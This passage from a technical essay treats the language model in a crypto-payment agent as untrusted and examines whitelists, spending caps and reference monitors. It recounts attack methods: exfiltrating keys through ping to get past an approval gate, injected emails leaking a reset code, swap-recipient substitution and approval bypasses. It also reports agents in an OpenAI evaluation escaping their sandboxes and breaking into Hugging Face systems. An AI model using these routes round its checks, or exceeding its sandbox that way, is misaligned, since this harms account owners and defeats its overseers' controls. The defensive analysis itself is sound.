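- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It runs on every attempt, without exception.
- It is small enough for people to analyze and test completely.

In the example wallet, the account's code plays this role. The model can't change it, and every payment goes through it. The rule is short, although a full contract account also needs code for signatures, keys and upgrades. Anderson's counterexample was the operating system GCOS III. With its supporting software, it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many for anyone to verify. He also assumed the hardware worked properly, much as the fifth premise assumes a working EVM.

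Anderson didn't accept failed attacks as proof of security. Organizations at the time hired "tiger teams" to break into their systems. If a team found no way in, he wrote, the owner still didn't know whether the system was secure. Surviving a round of prompt injection tests likewise doesn't show that a model is secure.

Saltzer and Schroeder turned ideas like these into eight design principles. Complete mediation means checking every access to every object. Least privilege means giving each program only the powers its job requires, which is why the agent has a separate key. Fail-safe defaults favor a whitelist over a list of forbidden payees, because somebody notices the failed payment when the company forgets to whitelist a supplier, whereas a thief it forgot to forbid may go unnoticed until the money is gone.

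They also described something close to a contract account, called a "protected subsystem". It is a collection of programs and data in which only those programs can access the data directly, and outsiders can call them only at specified entry points. Its owner can program any access rule, such as allowing access only during office hours or only when two people agree. Only a few advanced systems offered this in 1975, but now anyone who can pay the gas can deploy a contract on Ethereum that works this way.

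Saltzer and Schroeder warned that concentrating on mechanisms that are logically impossible to defeat can create false confidence in the whole system, because an attacker will look for an implementation error or wait for a hardware failure.

### Rules a monitor can and cannot enforce

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) asks which rules a monitor can enforce at all. His monitor follows a system step by step and stops it before a step that would break the rule. It has no information about what the system will do later or would have done under other circumstances. From this he derives three conditions on any rule it can enforce:

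- The rule must judge each history of events on its own, without comparing it with other possible histories.
- A violation must be permanent. If a history *h* breaks the rule, then *h* followed by any further events also breaks it.
- Every violation must show up after a finite number of steps.

Rules that meet these conditions are called safety properties. Informally, they require that some bad thing never happens. "Never more than 500 USDC in a day" is one, because any violation occurs at the payment that takes the total past 500, and no later event can undo it. The monitor can identify that payment and refuse it.

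"The right supplier is eventually paid" is not a safety property. However long the supplier has waited, the agent could still pay tomorrow, so the monitor never detects a violation it could block. Schneider gives the example of a customer who pays for a service. A monitor can forbid the seller to do anything except provide the service, but the seller can still do nothing.

If the rule is "the supplier is paid within 30 days", Schneider's monitor can detect a missed deadline but can't prevent one by stopping the agent. A contract account can do more, because it can make payments as well as refuse them. The company could record the invoice in the contract and let anyone trigger the payment on the due date. Somebody would still have to send that transaction, and the account would need enough USDC. The code also couldn't check whether the company had recorded the right supplier.

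The first condition rules out the policy the company probably wants most, that no stranger's text ever influences a payment. Whether an invoice influenced the agent depends on what the agent would have done without it, and the record of what actually happened doesn't contain that information. Schneider makes this point about information flow in general. A monitor can enforce only a substitute, such as a stricter rule that blocks harmless actions along with harmful ones.

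Some newer systems try to track where a request came from. The monitor in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), which builds on Anderson's and Schneider's work, considers which model call produced a message and which approvals led to an action. But *Kairos* (2026) argues that a monitor can only approximate where a request came from, and that nobody can fully specify the user's intent in advance. A monitor that can only allow or block a request will therefore sometimes refuse legitimate work or let an attack through. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) suggests enforcing caps and lists of approved counterparties as close to the wallet as possible, so that they hold even if the agent's other software misbehaves. Under this approach, judgments such as whether a permitted counterparty is suitable will often stay off the blockchain.

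Safety properties combine easily. If one monitor enforces the whitelist and another enforces the cap, together they enforce both rules. Adding restrictions never breaks a safety property, although it may make the system useless, as a daily cap of zero would.

### The model as an untrusted component

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, Gray Swan AI and several universities, applies this tradition to AI agents. It treats the model as an untrusted component and says the argument for a system's security should "hold across models". A more robust model is welcome, but security can't depend on it alone.

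The argument depends on the trusted computing base, the parts of the system that have to work correctly for the limit to hold. For the example wallet, these include the account's code and settings, the owner key, the USDC contract and the EVM. The paper assumes that the model may attack these parts too. A contract account therefore has to withstand any calldata that a hostile model can write, just as an operating system has to withstand any request from a hostile program.

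The paper examines eleven real attacks on agents and lists the security principles each one violated. By its count, all eleven involved insecure information flow, six involved excessive privileges, and three got around a check that should have applied to every request. In one, an attacker used a malicious instruction in a code file to make Claude Code, a programming agent, read secret keys and send them out. The agent needed human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown domains, but not for "ping", which tests a network connection. Ping looks up the domain name it is given, so the attacker had the agent put the secrets in that name.

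Schneider had warned about this kind of gap. A rule against sending messages works only if whoever writes it has identified every way to send one. Money in a contract account is easier to protect because the account's code defines the ways it can leave, though these include token approvals as well as transfers.

The paper acknowledges that enforcing a policy doesn't make it the right policy. For a rule such as "do not share sensitive data", someone has to decide what counts as sensitive, and the paper describes reliably translating such rules into code as an open problem. A spending cap largely avoids this difficulty because enforcing it only requires comparing numbers, though the company still has to decide whether 500 is the right number.

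The paper also addresses the objection that a sufficiently capable model will break out of any system built to contain it. Its main example is an incident during internal training and evaluation at OpenAI, with some safeguards disabled. Without direction from an outside attacker, OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were in separate sandboxes with restricted network access, but they shared a service for downloading software packages, which they used to communicate with one another and reach the internet. They also gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

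The paper replies that the containment failed because its designers hadn't applied the principles to the shared service, which could make outside connections on the agents' behalf. That explains the incident, but the same explanation would fit any breach, since a breach always means that some premise was false. The reply defends the argument's logic but doesn't show how often real systems satisfy its premises.

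The example wallet has a better chance of holding than those sandboxes did. The paper notes that containment is especially hard when it depends on large, general-purpose services, whereas the wallet's code has only a few functions. But anyone can read a contract's code on a public blockchain, so an attacker with a capable model can search it for mistakes before sending any transactions.

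## Whitelists: whom the agent may pay and what it may call

The example wallet's whitelist has two payees and one exchange, so it might seem enough to store three addresses. But a payment to the data supplier is a call to the USDC contract, and a rule that allowed every call to that contract would let the agent pay anyone. A useful whitelist can restrict calls at four levels:

- the token, meaning which assets the agent may spend or buy
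- the contract address, meaning which programs the account may call
- the function, meaning which operations of those programs the agent may use
- the arguments, meaning which values the agent may fill in, such as the payee

To make a payment in USDC, the account calls the USDC contract directly, so checking the contract address also checks the token. In a trade, the account calls the exchange and passes the tokens as arguments, so the code has to check them there. Otherwise an attacker could create a worthless token, offer it on the exchange and get the agent to buy it with USDC. The whitelist has to identify tokens by address because anyone can name a new token "USDC". Ether needs its own rule because it has no contract and is sent through a separate field of the transaction.

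### Running two calls through the check

Suppose the agent uses the exchange only to buy WETH, a token that anyone can redeem for the same amount of ether, which the company needs for gas fees. The wallet's code could then check each request like this:

```
check(contract, ether, calldata):
    if ether > 0: revert

    if contract == USDC and function(calldata) == transfer:
        payee, amount = arguments(calldata)
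        if payee not in [SUPPLIER, CLOUD_PROVIDER]: revert
        return amount

    if contract == EXCHANGE and function(calldata) == swap:
        sold, amount, bought, recipient = arguments(calldata)
        if sold != USDC or bought != WETH: revert
        if recipient != THIS_WALLET: revert
        return amount

    revert
```

The code returns the amount so the caps can use it. The last line reverts every call that matches neither entry. Real exchange functions usually have more arguments, such as a minimum number of tokens to receive.

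Now take the 40 USDC invoice and the 1 USDC payment to an address that the agent found in an email:

| Check | 40 USDC to the supplier | 1 USDC to the address in the email |
|---|---|---|
| Ether sent | 0, passes | 0, passes |
| Contract called | USDC, passes | USDC, passes |
| Function | transfer, passes | transfer, passes |
| Payee | supplier, passes | not listed, reverts |

The two calls go to the same contract and begin with the same four bytes. A whitelist without the argument level would allow both.

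A check can easily read the payee because its position in the calldata is fixed. Text and lists vary in length, so Ethereum's encoding puts a pointer in the fixed position and the content further along. If a check reads only the place where the content normally goes, an attacker can leave an approved value there and change the pointer so the function reads a different one. MetaMask's *Caveats reference* therefore recommends checking only fixed-size arguments by position, and describes checking the others this way as "tedious and error-prone".

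### The recipient inside a trade

One line of the pseudocode makes sure that the exchange sends the WETH to the wallet. Exchange functions often let the customer name a recipient for the tokens, so without that line a compromised model can request a trade of 100 USDC and enter the attacker's address. The contract, the function and both tokens are on the whitelist, and the amount is within the caps, so the trade goes through and the attacker receives about 100 USDC worth of WETH. Five of these trades use up the daily cap. The list of payees doesn't block these trades, because the USDC itself goes to the exchange.

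A programmer can require a particular recipient, as the pseudocode does, or take the choice away from the agent, as MetaMask's trading contract for delegated accounts does. The contract's swap function has a recipient argument, but only the contract itself can call that function, so the agent can't set the argument directly.

The same contract has a problem that a list of allowed arguments can't solve. It receives the details of a trade as a block of bytes and passes them to a separate swap contract. It decodes some of the block, but it also relies on a signature from MetaMask's trading service to confirm that the data is genuine. *Metamask Delegation Framework April 2025*, an audit of the code by Yaroshuk and Kobakhidze (2025), recommended that the contract also check how many tokens came back from the trade. MetaMask acknowledged the finding but didn't make the change, replying that it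 trusts its own service to supply proper data. The safety of these trades therefore depends partly on a server outside the blockchain.

### Approvals that outlast the agent

The pseudocode has no entry for the USDC contract's "approve" function. If the company had instead whitelisted every function of that contract, a compromised model could approve the attacker's address to take 10,000 USDC. A cap that counts transfers would not count this approval, and the attacker could later collect the money without running the wallet's code, even if the director had disabled the agent key by then.

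Allowing approvals only for the exchange is safer, but a large approval would let the exchange's contract take up to that amount at any time, including after someone finds a bug in it. The example wallet avoids this by never leaving an approval in place after a trade. The trading contract that Yaroshuk and Kobakhidze audited gives the swap contract an unlimited approval. The approval covers only the trading contract's own balance, which limits the risk because that contract holds users' tokens only during a trade.

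An agent can also use "approve" to make an account safer, because approving zero cancels a permission. MetaMask offers a rule that lets an agent revoke approvals and do nothing else. The rule has six switches, three for different kinds of token approval and three for Permit2, a shared contract that manages approvals. A company that tried to block approval functions one by one would have to know about all of these.

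Some tokens also accept a signed message instead of a call to "approve". If the wallet's code accepts messages signed with the agent key as valid, a compromised model can grant an approval without going through the whitelist check. The wallet should therefore reject such messages.

### Calls inside calls, and contracts that change

Some functions take a contract address and a block of calldata, then call that contract with that data for whoever asked. Programmers use them to combine several steps in one transaction. How dangerous they are depends on which account makes the inner call.

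A whitelist of contracts and functions doesn't restrict the agent if one of the listed functions can make any call. Contract accounts often have such a function, because the owner needs a way to make the account do things its programmer didn't plan for. MetaMask's account code, for instance, has an "execute" function that can call any address with any calldata. If the company whitelists "execute" on its own wallet and doesn't check the arguments, the agent can put a transfer of 10,000 USDC to a stranger inside the call. The transfer will go through because the whitelist check covers only the wallet contract and "execute", which are both listed.

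If an outside contract makes the inner call, the USDC contract treats the outside contract as the caller. The outside contract can then move the wallet's tokens only if the wallet has approved it to do so. If the wallet has given it a standing approval for 10,000 USDC, the attacker can tell it to call `transferFrom` and send him the money. If anyone can use the forwarding function, he doesn't need to compromise the agent.

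The wallet can unwrap each inner call and apply the same rules to it, or refuse calls that contain other calls. In the audited code, MetaMask's cap for multiple tokens takes the stricter approach and reverts if the agent submits several calls in a batch.

A whitelisted contract can also change after the company approves it. Many contracts are proxies, which keep their data at a permanent address but forward each call to a second contract that contains the program. An administrator can point the proxy to a different program. USDC works this way, and an exchange may too. The wallet's check doesn't detect the change, because the address, function and arguments are the same as before.

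If the exchange's administrator, or a thief with the administrator's key, installed a program that keeps customers' money, the example wallet would lose up to 100 USDC per trade and 500 USDC a day, because it never approves more than the current trade. A standing approval for 10,000 USDC would expose the whole balance. Storing a hash of the exchange's code would not help the company detect the replacement, because the proxy's code stays the same and only the pointer in its data changes. The company would do better to choose an exchange that nobody can upgrade, or one that announces upgrades early enough for the director to remove it from the whitelist.

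An administrator may be able to change what a contract accepts without replacing any code. For example, the owners of MetaMask's trading contract can change which service's signature it accepts and which swap contract it uses. Yaroshuk and Kobakhidze list these owners among the parties users must trust.

### MetaMask's Delegation Framework

The pseudocode builds one company's rules into one account. MetaMask's Delegation Framework lets an account owner assemble rules from ready-made parts. Each part is a small contract, called a caveat enforcer, that checks one condition. MetaMask's *Delegation* describes the process, which for the example company would go as follows:

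1. The director writes a delegation, a message that names the agent's account and lists the enforcers and their settings.
2. The director signs the message for the company's account and gives it to the agent. Nothing has to go on the blockchain yet.
3. To make a payment, the agent submits the delegation and the call it wants to a shared contract called the Delegation Manager.
4. The Delegation Manager verifies the signature and runs each enforcer's check.
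5. If they all pass, the Delegation Manager has the company's account make the call.
6. The enforcers can run again afterwards to check the result.

The agent holds the message that contains its limits, but a compromised model can't loosen them because an edited message no longer matches the director's signature. If any enforcer reverts, the EVM undoes the whole request, including any transfer already made.

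These are some of the rules the director could use for payments to the supplier:

| What the rule limits | MetaMask's name | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Contract address | allowedTargets | the USDC contract |
| Function | allowedMethods | a9059cbb, the selector for "transfer" |
| Argument | allowedCalldata | the supplier's address, starting at byte 4 |
| Amount per period | erc20PeriodTransfer | 500 USDC every 86,400 seconds |

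MetaMask counts bytes from zero, so byte 4 is the first byte after the selector. Each allowedCalldata rule compares one position with one value, so the director can't list both payees in one rule. He could commission a custom enforcer that accepts a list, or sign a second delegation for the cloud provider. But if each delegation has its own 500 USDC cap, the agent can spend 1,000 USDC a day.

Redelegation can avoid this. Someone who receives a delegation can pass on some or all of its authority, and every restriction in the original continues to apply. The director could put a single 500 USDC cap on a delegation to another of the company's accounts, then issue both of the agent's delegations from that account. The agent could also redelegate its authority, but it could only add restrictions.

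An agent with several delegations can choose which one to use. If the director signs a stricter delegation and forgets to cancel the old one, a compromised model will use the old one. MetaMask also has a rule that attaches a number to each delegation, so the owner can cancel earlier ones by increasing the account's current number. The director has to include this rule from the start, because he can't add it to a delegation the agent already holds.

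MetaMask's *Caveat enforcers* warns that a delegation without enforcers has "infinite and unbounded authority". This reverses the fail-safe default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended, since a forgotten rule gives the agent more power instead of less. MetaMask's toolkit reduces the risk by having the owner choose a scope, a basic set of limits, when creating a delegation. If the owner doesn't name a recipient, anyone who obtains the delegation can use it.

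MetaMask also warns that the enforcers don't guarantee the state of the account after a call. For example, a call that approves a later withdrawal can pass every check, and the money can still leave afterwards. Some enforcers compare balances before and after a call, which catches tokens that leave immediately. In a batch, though, one call may pay for a trade and a later one may collect the proceeds, so checking after each call would be too early. In 2024 MetaMask added checks that run before and after an entire batch. *MetaMask Delegation Framework* (Yang and Kravchenko, 2024) reports a review of this change, four new enforcers and several other updates that took five person-days.

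Long whitelists are a practical problem because checking them uses gas. One enforcer that Yaroshuk and Kobakhidze examined searched its list of tokens from the beginning each time. MetaMask wanted it to handle lists of 100 tokens, and the auditors warned that reaching an entry near the end might take more gas than a block allows. The agent would then be unable to spend a permitted token, but the failure wouldn't allow unauthorized spending. MetaMask fixed the problem by having the agent supply the token's position in the list.

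Gauntlet, a company that manages crypto investments, uses a Merkle tree to whitelist operations in its vaults. Software hashes the permitted operations in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single hash remains, which the vault's owner stores on the blockchain. Each request includes a proof that its operation belongs to the tree, which takes about ten hashes for a list of 1,000 operations. If any operation in a batch is unlisted, the whole batch reverts. The drawback is that nobody can tell from the stored hash alone what the vault permits, so an outsider needs a copy of the list to check the rules.

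### DX Terminal Pro

DXRG, a research group that builds experimental financial systems, tried a narrow whitelist with real money in DX Terminal Pro, a 21-day trading competition scheduled to end by 17 March 2026. Users put ether into 3,505 vaults, each a separate contract on the Base blockchain, and agents traded it for 12 memecoins, tokens that people buy mainly to speculate.

The agents deployed more than 5,000 ether and traded about $20 million in total, according to *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital*. Every trade carried a 2.3% fee, so the fees came to roughly $460,000. The system ran the same Qwen language model 7.5 million times, and each time the model had to buy, sell or do nothing. Users couldn't choose individual trades. They adjusted sliders for settings such as risk and trade size, wrote strategies in plain language, and could pause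 the agent or withdraw unspent ether.

The agents' key had what DXRG called the operator role, which let it trade but not withdraw funds or change the settings. In effect, the vault whitelisted only one function for this role, "swapV4".

"Operator" means different things on different systems. On the TON blockchain, the operator key of an "agentic wallet" has complete control over the wallet's balance. TON's documentation advises owners to deposit only what the agent is allowed to risk, so the deposit serves as the cap.

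DXRG's other limits were in several places. skills.sh's *DX Terminal Pro*, a set of instructions for AI assistants that manage a vault, gives the ranges for two of the user's settings. One is the largest share of the vault's ether that a single trade may use. The other is slippage, the difference the user will tolerate between the expected price and the actual one. Combined with the researchers' account, it gives this picture:

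| Limit | Where it applied |
|---|---|
| The operator may submit trades but not withdraw or change settings | Vault contract |
| The user must set the maximum trade between 5% and 100%, and slippage between 0.1% and 50% | Vault contract, when the user saves the settings |
| Each trade must involve a valid token, stay within the balance and respect the position and slippage limits | Off-chain policy layer, before submission |
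| The agent should follow the user's preferences for risk, trading frequency and holding time | Prompt |

The researchers report that a trade outside the size, slippage or token limits could not settle as submitted. They list these limits under "Backend / execution" and don't say whether the vault contract repeated the off-chain checks. If it didn't, the ban on withdrawals might give little protection against a thief with the operator key.

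The agents traded on Uniswap, an exchange where anyone can list a new token. If the vault accepted any token, the thief could create a worthless one and have the vault buy it from him, which would get him the ether without calling the withdrawal function. If the vault itself accepted only the 12 memecoins, he would have to find a way to profit from bad trades among those. Judging how safe the vaults were would require checking the contract's code to see which tokens it accepted.

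The vault's withdrawal function for the owner is better designed because, as listed by skills.sh, it takes only an amount, so an attacker can't specify a recipient. But the same instructions have the user store the owner's private key where a command-line AI assistant can use it, and they include ready-made commands for withdrawing ether and changing settings. The trading agent still couldn't withdraw anything, but a user who followed these instructions would let a general-purpose assistant withdraw all the unspent ether. The owner key also controls an ordinary account, so a compromised assistant could withdraw the ether and then send it to anyone. Few people seem to have taken this risk, as the page shows only three installations a week.

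### What the 99.9% settlement figure counts

The best-known number from DX Terminal Pro is its 99.9% settlement success rate. *Operating-Layer Controls* calculates this rate only from transactions that passed the policy checks and went to the blockchain. The rate excludes the model's unreadable requests and forbidden trades, which the software rejected before submission.

The figure therefore describes how reliably the system completed trades it had already accepted. If an attacker took over the model and ordered a thousand terrible trades within the limits, and all of them settled, the success rate would rise. It would also rise if the policy layer mistakenly approved a forbidden trade and the vault carried it out. To measure security, the researchers would have had to calculate the share of an attacker's harmful requests that reached the blockchain.

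The live run couldn't provide much evidence of that kind anyway. The agents' prompts contained market data, portfolio records and the owner's own strategy, and the tokens came from a fixed list, so a stranger had few places to plant an instruction. The researchers analyze errors of judgment, such as inventing trading rules, rather than attacks.

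## Caps: how much can leave, and how fast

The whitelist check in the previous section returns an amount, and a cap decides whether that amount may leave the account. A cap can apply to one transaction, to a period such as a day, or to the account's whole life. To enforce a cap per transaction, the code only has to look at the request. The other kinds also require a record of earlier payments:

| Cap | Example of the rule | What the account has to store |
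|---|---|---|
| Per transaction | No payment above 100 USDC | Nothing |
| Per fixed period | At most 500 USDC between one midnight and the next | One total, and the day it belongs to |
| Per rolling period | At most 500 USDC in any 24 hours | The time and amount of each recent payment |
| Over the account's life | At most 5,000 USDC ever | One total that never resets |

The example wallet has a cap per transaction and a cap per fixed period.

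MetaMask also offers a streaming cap, under which the agent's allowance grows every second until it reaches a maximum. The code has to store only the total spent, because it can calculate the total allowed from the time elapsed. The drawback is that unused allowance builds up. If the company set the allowance to grow by 500 USDC a day, up to 10,000, and the agent spent nothing for ten days, an attacker who then took over the model could move 5,000 USDC at once. Under MetaMask's fixed-period cap, unused allowance expires at the end of each period.

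### A daily cap in code

Written as code, the steps from the earlier proof need two stored numbers and the `check` function from the whitelist:

```
stored: day, spent_today

pay(contract, ether, calldata):
    if the agent key did not sign this request: revert
    amount = check(contract, ether, calldata)
    if amount > 100: revert

    today = block_time / 86400, rounded down
    if today != day:
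        day = today
        spent_today = 0

    if spent_today + amount > 500: revert
    spent_today = spent_today + amount
    make the call
```

Each block has a timestamp in seconds since the start of 1970, so dividing by 86,400 gives a number that rises by one at midnight UTC. The amounts are in whole USDC, not millionths, to make the code readable.

The code raises the total before it makes the call. If it made the call first, the called contract could submit another request signed by the agent before the first had finished, and the wallet would check the new request against the old total.

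A Coinbase contract for recurring payments keeps a similar record. According to Base's *Spend Permissions*, it tracks when the current period starts and ends and how much has been spent in that period. Each permission specifies a token, an allowance, a period in seconds, and start and end dates. The contract sends the money only to the spender's own address, so, as with Safe's sample code, an agent with an ordinary account can then send it to anyone.

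### How much can leave before someone notices

Suppose an attacker takes over the agent's model at 18:00 on a Friday and the director notices at 18:00 on Monday. If the agent has spent nothing that Friday, the attacker can move 500 USDC before midnight and another 500 on each of Saturday, Sunday and Monday, for a total of 2,000 USDC in only 72 hours.

A rolling cap would allow 1,500 USDC. The attacker could move 500 at 18:00 on Friday, but would have to wait until 18:00 on Saturday for the next 500 and 18:00 on Sunday for the third. The fourth 500 would become available just as the director stepped in.

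Both results follow from general bounds. Let *B* be the cap, *T* the length of its period and *H* the time until someone stops the agent. ⌈*x*⌉ means *x* rounded up to a whole number.

- **Fixed periods:** at most *B* × (⌈*H*/*T*⌉ + 1) can leave. If the attack touches *n* periods, all but the first and last lie completely inside it, and it also covers part of those two. So (*n* − 2) × *T* is less than *H*, which means that *n* is at most ⌈*H*/*T*⌉ + 1. Each period contributes at most *B*.
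- **Rolling periods:** at most *B* × ⌈*H*/*T*⌉ can leave. The attack divides into ⌈*H*/*T*⌉ stretches, none longer than *T*, and at most *B* can leave in each.

Neither bound can exceed the money in the account. For the example wallet, with 10,000 USDC and a 500 USDC daily cap, they give:

| Time until the director stops the agent | Fixed days | Rolling 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1,000 USDC | 500 USDC |
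| 24 hours | 1,000 USDC | 500 USDC |
| 72 hours | 2,000 USDC | 1,500 USDC |
| 7 days | 4,000 USDC | 3,500 USDC |
| 30 days | 10,000 USDC (everything) | 10,000 USDC (everything) |

If a daily cap of 500 USDC resets at midnight, an attacker can spend 500 USDC just before midnight and another 500 just after, so 1,000 USDC can leave within an hour. A company that can't afford to lose 1,000 USDC overnight should lower the cap to 250 USDC, or keep it at 500 and apply it over a rolling 24-hour period.

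Shorter fixed periods also narrow the gap. An hourly cap of 20.83 USDC allows about the same daily spending as a daily cap of 500 USDC, but at most 73 hourly allowances can fall within 72 hours, or about 1,521 USDC. But the agent couldn't pay its 40 USDC invoice under that hourly cap. Any cap has to be at least as large as the biggest legitimate payment, and for the same daily total, a shorter period means a smaller cap.

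A rolling cap is harder to run on a blockchain because the code has to add up recent payments. An attacker could make thousands of payments of a millionth of a USDC each, until adding them up took more gas than a block allows and the agent could no longer pay anyone. The wallet can prevent this by keeping one total for the current hour and one for each of the previous 24, then adding the 25 numbers. The sum covers slightly more than 24 hours, so it sometimes blocks a payment that a true rolling cap would allow, but it never lets spending exceed the cap.

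A second, longer cap can lower the bound further. Suppose the company adds a weekly cap of 1,000 USDC. If both caps use rolling windows, at most 1,000 USDC can leave in the 72 hours before the director notices. If both use fixed periods, the attacker could move 2,000 USDC by starting late on a Saturday and continuing into Tuesday, because the weekly cap would reset at the end of Sunday.

Over a long enough time, a periodic cap limits very little. A cap of 500 USDC a day allows 182,500 in a year if the company keeps topping up the account. The audit by Yaroshuk and Kobakhidze listed the lack of a deadline in MetaMask's periodic allowance as a minor issue, and MetaMask acknowledged it. An owner can add an expiry with a separate rule that makes the delegation valid only for a certain range of blocks. A lifetime cap is stricter because its bound doesn't depend on *H*. With a lifetime cap of 5,000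 USDC, an attack that nobody notices for a year still can't move more than 5,000. The legitimate agent also reaches the cap eventually, and the director has to look at the account before renewing the cap.

All these bounds assume that nobody raises the cap during the attack, which depends on who can use the owner key.

### A cap per transaction is not enough

An attacker can split a theft into many small payments. This costs some extra gas but takes little time, since one block can hold many transactions. A cap per transaction therefore bounds the total only if something also limits the number of transactions. MetaMask has a rule that limits how many times the agent can use a delegation. With a limit of 20 payments and a cap of 100 USDC each, at most 2,000 USDC can leave before the director has to sign a new delegation. Even without such a limit, a cap per transaction helps against mistakes.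 If the model misreads an invoice for 40.00 USDC as 4,000, the payment fails.

A cap set as a percentage of the account has the same problem. Suppose an account may trade at most 5% of its value at a time, each trade costs 2.3% in fees, and a compromised model makes 12 trades an hour for a day. The two percentages come from DX Terminal Pro, but the rest of the example is hypothetical.

Each trade costs 0.05 × 0.023 = 0.00115 of the account's value at that moment, or a little over a tenth of one percent. After 288 trades, the fraction left is

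0.99885²⁸⁸ ≈ 0.718

so the account has lost about 28% to fees, even if no price moved and every trade was at a fair rate. No single trade looks alarming. The attacker gets this result by trading an amount equal to about 12 times the account's starting value, which a cap on each trade doesn't prevent. (A later section reports a measured case of such a slow drain.)

In the example wallet, USDC sent to the exchange counts toward the daily cap. At the same 2.3% fee, a full day of malicious trading would cost 11.50 USDC in fees.

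### What the code has to count

The example wallet's spending is easy to add up because it is all in USDC on one blockchain, and nothing the wallet receives changes the total. A company that relaxes any of these conditions has to decide how to count spending toward its cap.

Caps on several tokens usually count each token separately. MetaMask's cap for multiple tokens gives each one its own limit and period, so the total that can leave is the sum of the limits. If the company allowed payments worth 500 dollars a day in each of three tokens, 1,500 dollars could leave in a day. The total is harder to judge when the periods differ. MetaMask's sample code allows one unit of one token per day and 0.01 ether per hour. By the fixed-period bound, the hourly limit allows up to 0.25 ether in 24 hours.

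Spending across several blockchains causes a similar problem, since a contract on one can't normally read a counter on another. Coinbase's *Spend Permissions* says that its contract runs on Base and several other networks. If a company gave its agent a permission for 500 USDC a day on each of three networks, each copy of the contract would enforce its own limit, and the agent could spend 1,500 USDC a day. The company can divide its budget among the networks in advance, but money reserved for one is then unavailable on the others. A wallet company that checks requests on its own servers can keep a shared total, as long as every request goes through them.

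Trades are harder to count because the agent receives something in return. If it sends 100 USDC to the exchange and receives WETH worth 99 USDC, the amount spent could be counted as 100 or as 1. The example wallet counts 100. This overstates the loss and can stop legitimate trading early, but it doesn't require a price for WETH. Counting only the net loss would let the agent trade more, but the code would have to value the WETH, and a wrong price would produce a wrong total.

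Net counting can also go wrong when money arrives for other reasons. If the code subtracted every deposit from "spent today", a customer's payment of 2,000 USDC would let the agent send 2,500 that day. The code should therefore credit only what the exchange returns within the same transaction.

A spender may collect approved tokens days after the approval, so the code should count the full approved amount immediately, even though the spender may never take it. Otherwise the money could leave on a day when the counter stood at zero.

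Finally, an owner may prefer a cap in dollars, especially for an account that holds several tokens. A contract account has no price information, so it would have to get prices from an oracle, a contract that publishes outside data on the blockchain. An error in the oracle's price changes how much the cap lets through. If the oracle reports 80% of a token's true value, a cap of 500 dollars lets through tokens worth 625 dollars. If it reports 1%, the same cap lets through 50,000 dollars. A cap in token units avoids this problem, but its dollar value changes with the token's price, so a cap of 0.2 WETH is worth twice as much after the price of ether doubles.

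### The caps in MetaMask's and Circle's agent wallets

MetaMask's agent wallet has a cap on outflow, while Circle, which issues USDC, sells an agent wallet with several transfer limits. Both companies check these limits on their own systems, whereas the MetaMask delegation rules described above are contracts.

MetaMask's *Outflow policy* sets a single US dollar cap on the value that can leave over a rolling 24 hours. The service simulates each transaction before signing it, estimates the value of the tokens that would leave, and adds this to the total once the transaction is submitted. A service that counts this way has to handle requests one at a time; otherwise, ten simultaneous requests could all be checked against the same outdated total and pass.

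Circle counts amounts of USDC and of EURC, its euro stablecoin. An owner who sets custom limits must set one per transaction, one per day, one per week and one per month, and none may be larger than the next. According to Circle's command reference, the day, week and month are rolling windows, and the remaining budget is shared across all supported EVM blockchains. An owner can also set limits for one blockchain, and the stricter value applies.

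| | MetaMask | Circle |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Rolling 24 hours | One transaction, and rolling day, week and month |
| Unit | Estimated US dollars | USDC and EURC |
| If the owner sets nothing | Asks for a limit at the first transaction | 100 USDC a month |
| When a request exceeds the cap | Asks the owner for two-factor approval | Rejects the request |
| Trades | Counts the value of every token sold | Counts once, when the wallet approves the exchange |
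| Known gaps | Signed approvals such as Permit2, and transactions it can't simulate | Approvals that already exist |

Circle's default limit of 100 USDC a month is severe. An attacker would need more than eight years to move the example wallet's 10,000 USDC, but the company could pay only two 40-USDC invoices each month. The default also applies when an owner removes a custom limit, so an owner who forgets to set a limit leaves the agent able to spend 100 USDC a month rather than the whole balance.

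How a cap counts trades can matter a lot for an agent that trades often. In MetaMask's example, an agent swaps 10 USDC for ether and later swaps the ether for DAI, another dollar stablecoin. The two swaps use up 20 dollars of the cap, although the account still holds nearly 10 dollars' worth of tokens. An agent that traded the same 100 dollars back and forth would exhaust a 500 dollar cap in five trades. This is inconvenient for legitimate trading, but it also limits the fees that a compromised model can run up.

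Circle's limits apply only to USDC and EURC, not to other tokens in the wallet. Circle advises owners to pair a limit with a whitelist of contracts on every blockchain the agent uses. The full amount of an approval counts toward the cap, so an agent that approves 400 USDC for a 10 USDC trade has used 400 USDC of its cap.

The gaps in the table's last row all arise because money can leave without a request that the company counts. MetaMask doesn't include signed approvals in its total, and tells owners to rely on their whitelists when it can't track an outflow reliably. A spender with an old approval can use it without going through Circle. Circle also lets users import an ordinary wallet into the same software using its private key, but according to the Circle reference, its spending policies don't apply to such wallets. If a company moved money from the capped wallet to an imported one,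 the cap would no longer apply to that money.

### A cap limits how many payments happen, not which

An attacker who can't exceed a cap can still do harm by using it up. Suppose a compromised model uses up the day's cap with five trades of 100 USDC just after midnight. When the supplier's 40 USDC invoice arrives that morning, the payment reverts, and it will keep reverting until the next day. If the attacker does this every night, the company may lose its data service.

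*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proves results about this problem in a formal model of agents. The model concerns leaks of private data, not money, but its budgets work like caps. A trusted planner fixes the agent's steps before the agent reads anything from a stranger. The language model may then obey an instruction in what it reads and make an extra tool call before the next planned step. A monitor limits the number of calls to a tool named Send, and each call it allows uses one unit of the budget, whether planned or injected.

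In the Budget Race example, the monitor allows one Send call. The agent reads its user's calendar and a private reset code, then an email, and is supposed to reply with the calendar if the email requests a meeting. The attacker's email requests both a meeting and the reset code. The agent obeys and sends the code to the attacker before the planned reply. This uses up the budget, so the monitor blocks the legitimate reply. Dongol proves that at most one Send call happens, as the rule requires, and that the reset code leaks.

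In Budget First, the agent instead sends the calendar before it reads the email. By then the budget is used up, so the monitor denies every injected Send call, whatever it contains. The proof holds however the model interprets the email and whenever it follows the injected instructions, but it covers only Send calls. The monitor still allows requests to the inbox, and an injected inbox request could carry a secret to an attacker who can observe it.

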